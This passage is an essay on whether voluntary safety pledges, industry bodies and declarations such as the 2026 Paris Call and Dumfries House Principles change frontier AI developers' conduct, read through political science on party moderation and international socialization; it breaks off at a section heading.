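# Do voluntary safety commitments and standards bodies moderate the conduct of AI developers?

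## What have AI developers joined, and what would count as moderation?

A voluntary safety commitment is a public promise by an AI company to act in a stated way, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. Breaking the promise carries no legal penalty in itself. Companies began making these promises to governments in 2023. Since then they have also founded an industry association, sent experts to the bodies that write technical standards, and signed a European code and several international declarations. The governments and campaigners who asked for this wanted some accountability while legislation was a long way off. Many of them also hoped that taking part would change the companies. Political scientists have studied the same idea in radical parties. They call it the inclusion-moderation hypothesis, the claim that a radical actor becomes more moderate when it joins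 a process with rules, such as elections.

The companies that matter most here are frontier AI developers, those that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time. General-purpose models can do many tasks, such as writing, programming and analysing data, without being built for any one of them. Frontier developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI. Some companies that have joined safety processes do other work. Nvidia designs chips, Hugging Face hosts other people's models, and Synthesia makes AI-generated video.

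The AI frontier moves, which affects what a commitment covers. When seven companies made commitments to the White House in July 2023, those about particular models applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", as Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post for the research organisation GovAI. This excluded GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and every other model already on the market, according to *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

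### How much each process constrains

How tightly a process binds a company depends on how precisely the text specifies what the company must do and whether anyone outside the company can penalize it for a breach.

A declaration of principles is the least binding kind of commitment because it states values and aims, and it is hard to name an act that would violate it. For example, the countries that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 affirmed that AI should be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Two honest readers could disagree about whether a given product meets that description.

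A specific pledge names an act. One of the promises the seven companies made to the White House in 2023 was to publish reports on the abilities and limits of each significant new model, and anyone can check whether such a report exists. A company that breaks its pledge mostly risks embarrassment, but it may also face legal consequences, even though the pledge is voluntary. Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out that the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has in the past treated breaking a public promise as such a practice.

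Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, complained in February 2025 that governments had slid from pledges back to principles. In *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, Olson set the specific testing commitments that companies gave around the Bletchley and Seoul summits against the statement from that month's Paris summit, which 60 countries signed and which called for goals such as making AI "trustworthy". (That statement is a different text from the Paris Call of November 2026, described below.)

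A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It can be far more exact than a pledge, with thresholds and a response for each. One weakness is that the developer can change it.

Companies in an industry body see something of one another's practice and can complain about a laggard, but they are also competitors with a shared interest in light rules. In a standards body, experts from companies, governments and elsewhere negotiate a technical or management standard, so no single developer controls the wording. Following the standard is usually optional until a customer, insurer or regulator asks for it. A code tied to a law is the most binding of the three. A company may decline to sign the code, but the legal duties behind it still apply, and a regulator can enforce them.

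The order is approximate. Some frameworks include a pause pledge, which is a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if required safeguards are not in place. Such a framework could restrain a company more than membership of a forum that exchanges good practice.

Five processes from 2023 to September 2026 cover most of this range. The most recent is the White House Accord, and *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, September 2026) lists the six companies that signed it.

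| Date | Process | Companies | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Eight promises on testing, security and disclosure |
| July 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | Founders: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Industry body for sharing safety practice |
| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier Safety Commitments | Sixteen at launch, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI | Promise to publish a safety framework |
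| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and others; xAI for the safety chapter only; Meta declined | A way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act |
| September 2026 | White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls and outside auditors, without legal force |

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI appear in every row. Meta has joined some initiatives but not others. It made the 2023 commitments, was not a founder of the Forum, joined at Seoul, refused the European code and signed the Accord. The effect of joining is harder to study because almost every leading Western developer has joined at least one initiative.

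### The Paris Call, November 2026

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about fifty heads of government, company executives, researchers and others, in Paris and by video. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic took part. The meeting ended with a declaration, which the Élysée published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

Official lists of the Paris declaration's signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia). It also lists four civil society organisations, including LawZero, the AI safety organisation of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.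 The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but only nine companies, omitting Sakana AI. Canada noted that the declaration was open to new endorsements and that updates were under way, which probably explains the extra states but does not explain why Sakana AI is missing.

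Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign the Paris Call. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still joined the discussion, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

The declaration has three parts. In the first, governments, researchers and developers agree to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, particularly cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of human control. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to set up a public repository. The second part, on responsibility, contains most of the promises specific to developers. In the third, on warning, signatories see value in sharing timely information on serious incidents and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments also promise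 confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The strength of the developers' promises varies with the verb used. They "commit" to disclose the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models. They also commit to have mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use, which is the most concrete item in the text. They only "acknowledge" a risk that safeguards could be removed from models that anyone can download. They "recognize the importance" of continuous risk management, real-time monitoring and reporting lines that protect internal researchers.

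Developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a manner "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already admits evaluators on its own terms could keep this promise without changing anything. The signatories also commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have established or recognised, but this requires nothing of them where a country has no such standards.

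The French presidency presented the Call as the first text to unite company commitments behind a coordinated international response to the risks of the most advanced models, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). This overstates its novelty, since the declaration itself cites the Seoul commitments of 2024 as groundwork. Libnanews's *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the Élysée's communiqué gave no timetable or system of sanctions. Stanciuc added that the signatories had set no shared limits on risk, and reported that the French safety group CeSIA judged the text to lack teeth. On the scale above, the Call is mostly a declaration of principles, with a few specific pledges.

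### The Dumfries House Principles, December 2026

The most recent text, the Dumfries House Principles, is weaker still. In September 2026 King Charles III invited AI executives to Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland, to consider whether they could support common principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private policy discussions, then held confidential talks with the participants and published ten principles on 4 December, the day of a royal reception at Buckingham Palace. *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies whose people contributed.

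Under the principles, AI should serve people and the environment and be "safe, honest and transparent by design", as quoted in the Associated Press's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. Developers should address "potential existential risks", meaning risks to the survival of humanity. Some of the ten principles are more pointed. Freedom Bunker's *'Little Time To Lose'* (2026) quotes the line that "technical power confers no right to govern", and describes another principle that humans must actually make decisions to kill, to convict, or to deny someone care or liberty, rather than approve them as a formality. According to the same article, red lines on biological weapons, AI that copies itself without human help, and attacks against critical systems should require international agreement. The National quoted the sentence closest to a legal idea, that developers and those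 who deploy AI "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms".

None of this comes with enforcement or a duty to report. The foundation said its aim was "not to prescribe a regulatory system". It is also unclear what joining involved. The BBC reported that the companies had agreed on the principles, as relayed by Antena 3 in *Giganții AI s-au întâlnit cu Regele Charles și au convenit 10 reguli*. But according to Freedom Bunker, no company formally signed, and royal sources cited the firms' help with drafting and their presence at the reception as evidence of voluntary support. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, also found no list of signatories. A critic trying to hold a company to the principles would first have to show that the company had accepted them.

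Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, said he valued the initiative because "it looks beyond regulation" to questions about human values, according to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who heads an association for safe and ethical AI, also welcomed the principles, but said that after the recent cyberattacks companies could no longer carry on as if they were the ones who decide what happens, Antena 3 reported. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a global agreement that leaders would ratify at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027.

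Google did not sign the Paris declaration, which contained a few checkable promises. Less than a month later, its laboratory helped write principles that nobody had to sign. Google may have been avoiding constraint, or it may have objected to something particular in the Paris text. Its absence from the signatories is not enough to show which.

### What moderation means for a company

For a political party, moderation usually means giving up violence or extreme aims, but a company needs its own definition. Behavioural moderation is a change in what the company does, whatever its leaders believe. For example, it might test more thoroughly, admit outside evaluators, guard its models better, report its failures, or delay a product it could have sold. Normative moderation is a change in what the company and its people regard as acceptable. An executive who once considered it normal to release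 a model without outside testing and now considers it wrong has moderated normatively, even if the company's testing rules have not changed.

A firm's behaviour can moderate without a change in its norms. For example, a firm may adopt outside testing because a large customer insists on it, while its managers still think it a waste of time. The testing may well stop when the customer leaves.

Norms are also much harder to observe, because most of the evidence is what executives choose to say in public. Freedom Bunker reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, responded to the September meeting at Dumfries House by arguing that safe deployment is each company's responsibility, not a matter for a coordinated pause. Days later he told an interviewer that if laboratories cannot make their models safe, "we have to shut the labs down". The two remarks are compatible, but heard separately they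 would give very different impressions of what he finds acceptable.

Moderation should be measured against what the same company would have done over the same period if it had not joined. Perfect safety is too strict a baseline, since every company would fail, and the worst competitor's conduct is too lenient, since nearly every company would pass. Nobody can observe what the company would have done, so it has to be estimated from the company's earlier record and from the conduct of similar companies that did not join. Unchanged procedures are weak evidence of unchanged caution, because the models' abilities also change. If a developer spends two weeks on safety tests in 2026, as it did in 2023, but the newer model can do far more damage, the same routine leaves more risk for everyone else.

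### Three tests

The most direct test compares a company's conduct before and after it joins. If a developer published no evaluation results until it signed a pledge and published them regularly from then on, the pledge is a plausible cause. But the prospect of a new law, or alarm across the industry after a serious accident, could also explain the change if it arose in the same months. A comparison that starts on the day of signing can also miss a real effect, because a company may improve its practices shortly beforehand so that it can sign safely.

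A second test compares members with non-members over the same period, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally. Its main weakness is the selection effect, a difference between the groups that existed before anyone joined. In an invented example, Firm A scores 80 out of 100 on a measure of safety practice, signs a pledge, and still scores 80 a year later. Firm B never signs and scores 40 both times. A newspaper that then compares the two will correctly report that signatories outperform non-signatories by 40 points, even though signing had no effect. Careful firms found the pledge easy to sign because they already did most of what it required.

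In general, the gap between members and non-members is a sum:

observed gap = effect of joining on the members + gap that would have existed anyway

For the invented firms this is 40 = 0 + 40. The usual remedy, called difference-in-differences, is to combine the two tests and compare changes instead of levels. Suppose that an accident alarms both firms during the year, so that A rises from 80 to 90 and B from 40 to 50. If we used a before-and-after test on A alone, we would attribute A's 10-point rise to the pledge. Subtracting B's change from A's gives (90 − 80) − (50 − 40) = 0, which is correct if both firms would have changed by the same amount without the pledge.

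The method can also mislead, because if A improves its testing as a result of the pledge and B copies it, both scores rise and the method estimates an effect of zero, even though the pledge improved testing at both firms. No calculation of this kind can be very precise for AI developers, since one process has seven signatories and another has ten, and many of them are the same companies.

The third test, which needs no group of outsiders, is whether keeping a promise means losing revenue, time or a lead over a rival. A promise fails this test if the company would have done the thing anyway, or if nobody could tell that it had not. Careful and careless firms can both easily make such a promise, so signing it does little to tell them apart, and keeping it does not show that anything has changed.

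The same commitment can be easy to keep at one time and hard at another. Installing the shutdown mechanisms of the Paris Call is a modest engineering task compared with training a frontier model, but using one in the middle of a training run, while a competitor carries on, could set a company back by months. At a Buckingham Palace reception, George Osborne, who heads OpenAI's work with governments, spoke of a responsibility to ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress". Saying this required no sacrifice, but acting on it will require one when a finished model is waiting for release and the safeguards are not ready.

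## Why would inclusion moderate a political party?

Comparing members with non-members can show that joining changed an organisation, but not why. The reason matters because a party that gives up violence only to win votes may take up arms again if the government cancels elections. Political scientists have proposed several reasons why taking part in elections might moderate a radical party, and each depends on particular conditions.

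### From socialist parties to Islamist ones

The argument began with Europe's socialist parties. In *Political Parties*, published in English in 1915, the sociologist Robert Michels argued that a few leaders come to control every large organisation and end up valuing its survival above its original aims. A revolutionary party with offices, newspapers and paid officials had a lot to lose from a failed revolution.

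Later scholars studied how elections affected such parties. Adam Przeworski and John Sprague examined socialists in *Paper Stones* (1986), and Stathis Kalyvas examined Catholic parties, which had at first resisted liberal and democratic principles. According to Schwedler's (2011) review of the debate, *Can Islamists Become Moderates?*, these studies found that both groups entered politics expecting quick gains, became enmeshed in the system, and compromised on their original objectives.

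Samuel Huntington described inclusion as a trade-off between participation and moderation in *The Third Wave* (1991), a book on the spread of democracy in the late twentieth century. Opposition groups give up violence and revolution, accept the existing social, economic and political institutions, and pursue power through elections and parliament. In return, the government lets them take part. In his account, moderation is partly a condition of entry, so some of the change happens before the party contests its first election.

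A government will only accept such a bargain if it believes the party will keep its word once in power. In a 2000 article, Kalyvas compared Belgium's Catholic party of the 1880s with the Islamic Salvation Front in Algeria in the early 1990s. He argued that the Catholics could make a believable promise because a centralised church could hold their party to it, while Islam has no such authority. Schwedler objected that he had compared a whole religion with the institutions of one Christian church, and that his evidence was really about struggles over religious authority in Algeria at that time. Even if she is right, someone still has to be able to make a promise on behalf of the whole movement, and the other side has to believe it.

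Most of the recent work concerns Islamists, a broad term for political actors who base their programme of reform on the teachings of Islam. Scholars disagree about what "moderate" means. Some apply it to any group that works through legal channels, whatever its aims. Others judge a group by its aims, and call even a peaceful party radical if it wants to remake the state. Schwedler pointed out that in studies of democratic transitions, the moderates were often people who accepted limited reforms and left the ruling elite's power intact, so the radicals might be the real democrats. She and Janine Astrid Clark had earlier proposed dropping the labels and describing a group's position on each issue, since a party can be flexible about elections but rigid about the status of women.

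### Votes, repression and the organisation

In *Muslim Reformers in Iran and Turkey*, a study of two reform movements, Tezcür tested what he called moderation theory. The theory combines three pressures on a radical group that becomes an electoral party: the search for votes, the fear of repression, and the need for resources to maintain the organisation.

A party that wants to govern usually needs more votes than its committed supporters have, so it moves towards the voters in the middle. Suppose a country has 100 voters spread across five positions, from 1 (overturn the system) to 5 (keep everything as it is), and each votes for the nearer of two parties. The established party is at 4, and the radical party is at 1 and considering a move to 3. The table lists the radical party's votes first.

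| Voters at positions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Party stays at 1 | Party moves to 3 | Party moves to 3, voters at 1 stay at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 20, 30, 20, 15 | 35 to 65 | 65 to 35 | 50 to 35 |
| 35, 10, 10, 10, 35 | 45 to 55 | 55 to 45 | 20 to 45 |

In the first country, the party gains from the move even if its most radical supporters abstain in disgust. In the second, where voters cluster at the extremes, the same move wins only ten extra votes and ends in a heavy defeat if those supporters stay at home. The search for votes therefore moderates a party only if there are enough voters in the middle, those voters believe the party has changed, its old supporters have no more attractive alternative, and the authorities count the votes honestly. If the search for votes is moderating a party, its platform should soften before elections, mainly on the issues that matter to undecided voters.

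The party also has to want to win, and Hamid (2011) doubted that Islamist parties always do. Charles Kurzman and Ijlal Naqvi had tallied 89 parliamentary contests in the Muslim world over forty years and found that the median Islamic party took 15.5 percent of the vote. Hamid argued that such parties are often ambivalent about power and lose elections on purpose. A party that doesn't want to govern has little reason to court centrist voters. It may still behave cautiously, but because it fears the regime would repress it if it won.

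Repression affects an electoral party more than an underground one because the state can easily identify its candidates and find its offices. Tezcür told Schwedler that Islamists who organise to seek mass support expose themselves to constant state surveillance, and that their vulnerability to a crackdown makes a radical agenda harder to pursue. Repression moderates a party this way only if the state can hurt the party and hurts it less when it moderates. If the police arrest moderates and militants alike, a party gains no safety by moderating. Schwedler noted that even committed moderates may turn to violence under severe repression or complete exclusion. We should expect a party that moderates out of fear to grow bolder when the threat recedes, and to be most careful about the issues its rulers care about most, which may have little to do with democracy.

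Michels's argument, applied to elections, is that the need to maintain an organisation moderates a party. Campaigning takes staff, branches, money and candidates, and a party that spends its resources on these has little left for a revolution. Its officials' jobs also come to depend on the party remaining legal. This pressure could restrain even a party that never comes close to governing, provided its organisation is large enough to be worth protecting. If it did, we would expect the party's leaders to avoid risks to its funds or legal status even where a bolder line would win votes.

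All three pressures act on what a party does. Omar Ashour studied why armed Islamist groups in Egypt and Algeria gave up violence and concluded that pressure alone was not enough. He named four factors: state repression, specific inducements to change, contact with people outside the group, and leaders with the standing to justify the change to their followers. Every group in his study had some initial incentive to lay down its arms, but those that lacked any of the other three factors did not complete the process.

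### Learning from rivals, persuading one's own side

Carrie Rosefsky Wickham's explanation centres on contact with outsiders. She studied the founders of Egypt's Wasat (Center) Party, who broke with the Muslim Brotherhood in 1996. She distinguished strategic adaptation, in which politicians adopt a moderate position because it is useful and can drop it when it no longer is, from political learning, in which experience changes their beliefs. The future Wasat leaders had shunned leftists in the 1970s and 1980s, but by the 1990s they were working with them for wider political freedoms. In Wickham's account, positions they had taken for "instrumental" reasons gradually became matters of principle.

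Learning of this kind requires repeated dealings with rivals and a shared goal. Wickham thought a limited political opening under a hostile regime could be enough, without full democracy. If this learning occurs, party members who worked alongside rivals should change more than members of the same party who did not, and they should keep their new views when the alliance no longer brings any advantage.

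Schwedler saw a gap in this explanation. People can also learn radicalism, for example by negotiating with a regime that never intended to reform. Two people may go through the same experience and only one may change. Saying that this person "learned" describes the change without explaining it. Wickham also treated cooperation with rivals as a cause of changed beliefs, whereas Schwedler treated it as a consequence.

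Schwedler's own explanation is that an ideological party's red lines can move when its members debate whether a new practice is acceptable on the party's own terms. Red lines are things members regard as forbidden, however useful they might be. Clark found in Jordan, for instance, that many Islamists would not discuss with other parties any question that Islamic law fully settles. Schwedler's *Faith in moderation* compares Jordan's Islamic Action Front with Yemen's Islah party. The Jordanian party argued at length over whether Islam permits taking part in pluralist politics, then voted, and the losers accepted the result. The Islah party, which was more divided internally, held no comparable debate. Each practice that members accept makes the next one easier to defend, so the party can justify a growing range of practices to them.

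This mechanism requires a party that really argues about its principles and has a procedure whose outcome binds the dissenters. Ashour thought it also needed a charismatic leader, someone followers regard as pious, learned and proven in struggle. Schwedler disagreed, holding that the debate and the vote produced the change. Stacey Philbrick Yadav, who studied Islamists in Lebanon and Yemen, added that leaders must make the religious case in public as well as inside the party. The evidence in each case is the minutes, resolutions and sermons in which the party defends the new practice by its own creed. If a party changes its behaviour without giving its members a reason, it has probably only adapted.

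### Whose moderation, and in what order?

Schwedler found that scholars who wrote about "moderation" were often explaining different things. Some meant moderation in a group's behaviour, such as whether a party contests elections or uses violence. Others meant moderation in a group's ideology, which they studied through platforms, internal documents and party debates. A smaller number meant moderation in the ideology of individuals, and tracked what particular people said they believed over many years.

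A party's official positions can become more moderate without any member changing their mind. Suppose hard-liners hold seven of the ten seats on a party's executive, then three of them retire and moderates replace them. Moderates now have a majority of six to four, and the party's positions change. Mona El-Ghobashy described something close to this in Egypt's Muslim Brotherhood, where a generation that had come of age on university campuses gained influence at the expense of elders shaped by prison.

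The evidence is also weaker for what parties believe than for what they do. Whether a party stood for election is public, and so is its platform. Kurzman and Naqvi found that Islamist parties over time wrote more in their platforms about democracy and the rights of women and minorities, and less about jihad and Islamic law. But Michaelle Browers, who studied cooperation between Islamists, socialists and liberals, warned against taking liberal language as proof of liberal views. Interviews give better evidence of what individuals think, but researchers mostly meet the people who are easiest to reach, such as leaders in big cities who write blogs and talk to foreigners. These leaders may not resemble members in the countryside.

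Most studies of parties assume that new opportunities change a party's incentives, then its behaviour, and finally its beliefs. The change in beliefs is the least certain step. A party might come to believe in compromise through years of practising it, or through having to defend it to its members, but it might also compromise for decades without believing in it.

Tezcür proposed that belief and behaviour can change together or in either order. He argued that elections will not moderate a party whose leaders lack the ideas to rethink their worldview, and in that sense belief has to change before behaviour. These ideas may come from the leaders' own lives, from new reading and acquaintances, or from a younger generation that challenges them.

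Browers went further and denied that cooperation between rivals causes moderation, arguing that it cannot begin unless someone involved is already moderate. Tezcür similarly argued that elections moderate people who have already abandoned a radical outlook. If so, inclusion may make moderates more visible and powerful without creating any. This is the same selection effect, but within a single party. It is a serious problem for the hypothesis because few of the groups scholars have studied had ever tried to overthrow a government by force. Most studies have therefore observed fairly moderate groups becoming somewhat more moderate.

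Other work questions whether inclusion is the cause of moderation. Berna Turam studied Turkey, where the Islamist movement moderated even though the army repeatedly removed Islamists from power. She also noticed that secular Turks became more accepting of Islamists over the same period. The two groups had adjusted to each other, so a study of the Islamists alone would have missed the change among secular Turks.

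Inclusion can have drawbacks even when it fully moderates a party. Tezcür argued that the moderation of reformers in Iran and Turkey may have held back democracy, which he called the paradox of moderation. An opposition that has learned to avoid confrontation puts less pressure on an authoritarian state, which is one reason such states offer inclusion. Whether this outcome counts as a failure depends on whether the goal was to calm the opposition or to make the country freer.

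### States in international institutions

Scholars of international relations have similarly asked whether membership of an international institution changes what a state wants or only what it does. Usually no court can force a member government to comply, and its voters rarely pay attention. In both respects, the government resembles a company that has made a voluntary promise more closely than a political party does.

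Jeffrey Checkel's *Why Comply?* describes two rival schools of scholars, one that explains compliance by coercion, costs and material incentives, and another that explains it by social learning and shared norms. *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe* (Checkel 2005) draws on both to set out three mechanisms. Under strategic calculation, a government complies because it gains more than it loses. Under role playing, its officials habitually do what people in their position are expected to do, without weighing each decision. Under normative suasion, arguments convince them that the norm is right. Checkel (2004) reserved the term "deep cooperation" for the results of persuasion, because only persuasion changes a participant's preferences or sense of identity.

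Alastair Iain Johnston concentrated on persuasion and social influence. Social influence means that a state conforms because it wants approval and status from the other members, or fears losing them. It can work on a government that thinks the norm is mistaken, as long as the government cares what the group thinks and the group can see what it does. Persuasion works only if the audience is still open to changing its mind. *Social States*, Johnston's later book on China, adds mimicking. A newcomer copies what established members do because copying is the safest way to get by in an unfamiliar setting, and it may do so before forming any view of the rules.

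Rhetorical entrapment differs from all of these because it starts with something the participant has already said. Schimmelfennig developed the idea in *The Community Trap* to explain why the European Union agreed to admit the formerly communist countries of Central and Eastern Europe. In the early 1990s only three of the twelve members, Britain, Denmark and Germany, wanted an early and firm commitment. Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland stood to lose farm and regional subsidies to poorer newcomers, and France feared a shift of influence towards Germany. The applicants had little bargaining power. Most of them did roughly 40 to 65 percent of their trade with the Union, while the whole region accounted for no more than 5 percent, on average, of the members' external trade. Yet in March 1998 the Union opened the accession process with ten of these countries and began detailed negotiations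 with five.

Schimmelfennig's explanation starts with the declarations European Community leaders had made since the 1950s that the Community was open to all the free peoples of Europe. Its founding treaty also allowed "any European state" to apply. Making this offer carried little risk while half the continent was under communist rule. After 1989, the new democracies and their supporters quoted these declarations and asked the Community to live up to them. Reluctant governments had not changed their minds about their interests, but they could not openly oppose enlargement without damaging their credibility as members.

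Entrapment works only if the government has publicly endorsed the standard, whether sincerely or for convenience. The standard must also be clear, because a government accused of contradicting it will try to reinterpret it, question whether it applies, or appeal to a competing value. Someone has to expose the contradiction, and the government has to care about its reputation with those listening. Schimmelfennig called the result silencing, meaning that opposition to the policy disappears from public debate without real agreement.

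His later work gives reputation a smaller part. Schimmelfennig (2005), in *Strategic Calculation and International Socialization*, argued that the former communist states that had violated liberal norms came to respect them through repeated rewards and penalties over a long period, and that this required the prospect of joining the European Union and NATO on condition of compliance. His earlier argument was about existing members, whom embarrassment moved to keep a promise, whereas this one is about applicants with a poor record, who needed a large reward to change how they governed. In a debate about whether entrapment still explains enlargement, Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues (2024), in *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis*, found strong support for the theory overall. They cautioned that populist and non-liberal forces now compete with the values it relies on.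 Accusing a government of betraying those values puts little pressure on it if it rejects them.

A single act of compliance looks the same under all of these mechanisms. Observers can tell the mechanisms apart when something changes, such as the reward, the audience or the people in charge.

| Mechanism | Why the participant complies | Trace to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic calculation | Compliance pays | Conduct follows the reward, and lapses soon after it ends |
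| Role playing | The position comes with expectations | Officials comply routinely while in post, even on matters too small to bring a reward, and may stop when they move elsewhere |
| Mimicking | Copying others is safe | Procedures and wording closely resemble those of established members, with little explanation of their purpose |
| Social influence | Approval and status | Compliance is better where other members can observe it |
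| Persuasion | The participant thinks the norm is right | Private documents match public statements, and compliance continues when it becomes costly |
| Rhetorical entrapment | Critics can quote earlier promises | Open opposition stops, while disputes continue over wording, scope and timing |

Silence is the hardest of these traces to interpret. A government may stop objecting because it is embarrassed, has come to agree, or has been offered a concession in private. Schimmelfennig acknowledged that he had no direct evidence of what the reluctant governments were thinking, and that the absence of certain statements would often be his most important indicator. He relied on public speeches and documents because the confidential records would stay closed for a long time. With those records, a researcher could check whether the objections had ended or had continued in private.

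## Did inclusion moderate the parties it was tested on?

Jordan resumed national elections in 1989, and newly unified Yemen held its first in 1993. Both countries let Islamist parties compete, but the ruler stayed in place whatever the result. Schwedler compared the main parties, Jordan's Islamic Action Front and Yemen's Islah, because they had similar access to politics but developed differently. She counted a party as more moderate if its worldview had become less rigid and more tolerant of other perspectives. A party could therefore moderate and still hold positions most liberals would reject.

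By the mid-1990s the Front was cooperating routinely with leftists and liberals. Islah as a whole made no such change, even though its alliance with Yemen's ruling party began to break down in 1994 and it had good reason to look for new partners. Schwedler traced the difference to the Front's internal debates and binding votes, and thought that holding the debates mattered more than their content. Factions sometimes tried to cheat. In 2010 one group still had a quorum after its rivals had left an adjourned meeting, so it reopened the meeting and took a controversial vote. The party's legal committee ruled the vote invalid.

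A comparison of two parties cannot isolate one cause. Islah brought together tribal leaders, businessmen, and both moderate and radical Islamists. These divisions could explain both why it held no serious debate and why it changed so little. It did eventually start cooperating with the left. In December 2002 a leader of the Yemeni Socialist Party addressed Islah's general conference as a guest, and a radical in the audience shot him dead. The two parties still made a pact for the 2003 elections. The Socialists agreed not to campaign in 130 constituencies, and Islah agreed not to run in 30. By then Islah had lost all its ministries and needed allies. Incentives seem to have changed what the party did, though years later than in Jordan, and not all its leaders accepted the alliance.

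### Cooperation and its limits

The Front's cooperation with other opposition parties was narrow. *Islamists at the Ballot Box* (Barsalou 2005), written for the United States Institute of Peace, summarises Janine Astrid Clark's study of a committee of thirteen Jordanian opposition parties, in which the Front sat with communists, Baathists and other leftists. The parties met often, rotated the post of spokesperson every three months, and sent joint memoranda to the king. The Front proudly called the committee a democratic model for the Arab world, but Clark found no evidence that it had compromised any core position. The committee avoided the hardest questions because the Front's members would not compromise on them, so years of meetings put little pressure on their views about those questions.

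Clark (2008) described similar avoidance over the role of women in the party. The Front's leaders left the argument unsettled because a firm policy might divide the members. They judged each case separately and promoted women when this was strategically useful. Schwedler's explanation therefore covers only part of the party's record.

Carrie Rosefsky Wickham found more change, though mostly in small parties. According to Barsalou, she studied the Muslim Brotherhood in Egypt, the Front in Jordan, the Islamic Constitutional Movement in Kuwait, and two breakaway groups, the Wasat parties of Egypt and Jordan. The three large organisations had all accepted democracy as a set of procedures but had moved less on rights. Some leaders of the Kuwaiti movement still opposed votes for women, and the Front's leaders opposed a temporary law that gave women a right to uncontested divorce. The Wasat parties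 had gone further on the position of women and non-Muslims, and Wickham attributed this to their sustained dialogue and coalition-building with secular parties.

In Egypt and Jordan, however, the leaders most willing to revise their core values had left the large organisations or stayed independent, and their new parties had few followers. A study of Wasat alone would find much more moderation than a study of the Brotherhood alone, and neither would measure the movement as a whole.

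### Turkey's AKP

Turkey's Justice and Development Party (AKP) once looked like the best example of an Islamist party that had moderated. Its founders came from parties that the courts had closed. They presented the AKP as conservative, promised to take Turkey into the European Union, and won the 2002 election. Tezcür wrote before 2010, when the party still seemed moderate. He defined ideological moderation as accepting ideas compatible with popular sovereignty, political pluralism and limits on arbitrary state power.

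The AKP later failed the last of these criteria. Police broke up mass protests in 2013. After an attempted military coup in 2016, the government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, and in 2017 it won a referendum that replaced parliamentary government with a powerful presidency. In 2025 the authorities jailed the mayor of Istanbul, President Erdoğan's main rival. The party still contests elections and has not introduced Islamic law, so it has not simply returned to its predecessors' programme.

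One explanation is that the AKP's leaders had concealed their aims all along. Another is that they moderated while the army, the courts and the hope of EU membership constrained them, and stopped when those constraints weakened. As late as 2008, the Constitutional Court came within one vote of closing the party. Years in power may also have changed what the leaders wanted. The timing fits the second explanation well but doesn't rule out the first, because a party hiding its aims would also wait until nobody could stop it. On any of these accounts, the AKP's early moderation was a poor guide to what it would do with fewer constraints.

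### Ballots and violence together

Some movements enter parliament and continue to use violence. *Inclusion without moderation* (2018), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Delaware, examined three of them: Shia Islamism in Lebanon, Hindu nationalism in India and Buddhist nationalism in Sri Lanka. It tested whether four conditions were necessary for such violence: a perceived religious duty, a lack of legal ways to pursue the group's aims, the tactical usefulness of violence, and stories that stir up fear and hostility towards outsiders. Only the stories were present in every case.

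The dissertation includes only cases in which violence continued. That is a reasonable way to look for necessary conditions, since one violent movement without a proposed condition rules it out. But it cannot show how often inclusion fails, or whether peaceful movements tell equally hostile stories. The result also depends on whether one studies a party or the wider movement around it. Other scholars have cited India's Bharatiya Janata Party, the main Hindu nationalist party, as an example of moderation through democratic inclusion. A party can soften its platform to win coalition partners while other organisations in the same movement keep attacking minorities.

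### A moderate party squeezed in Israel

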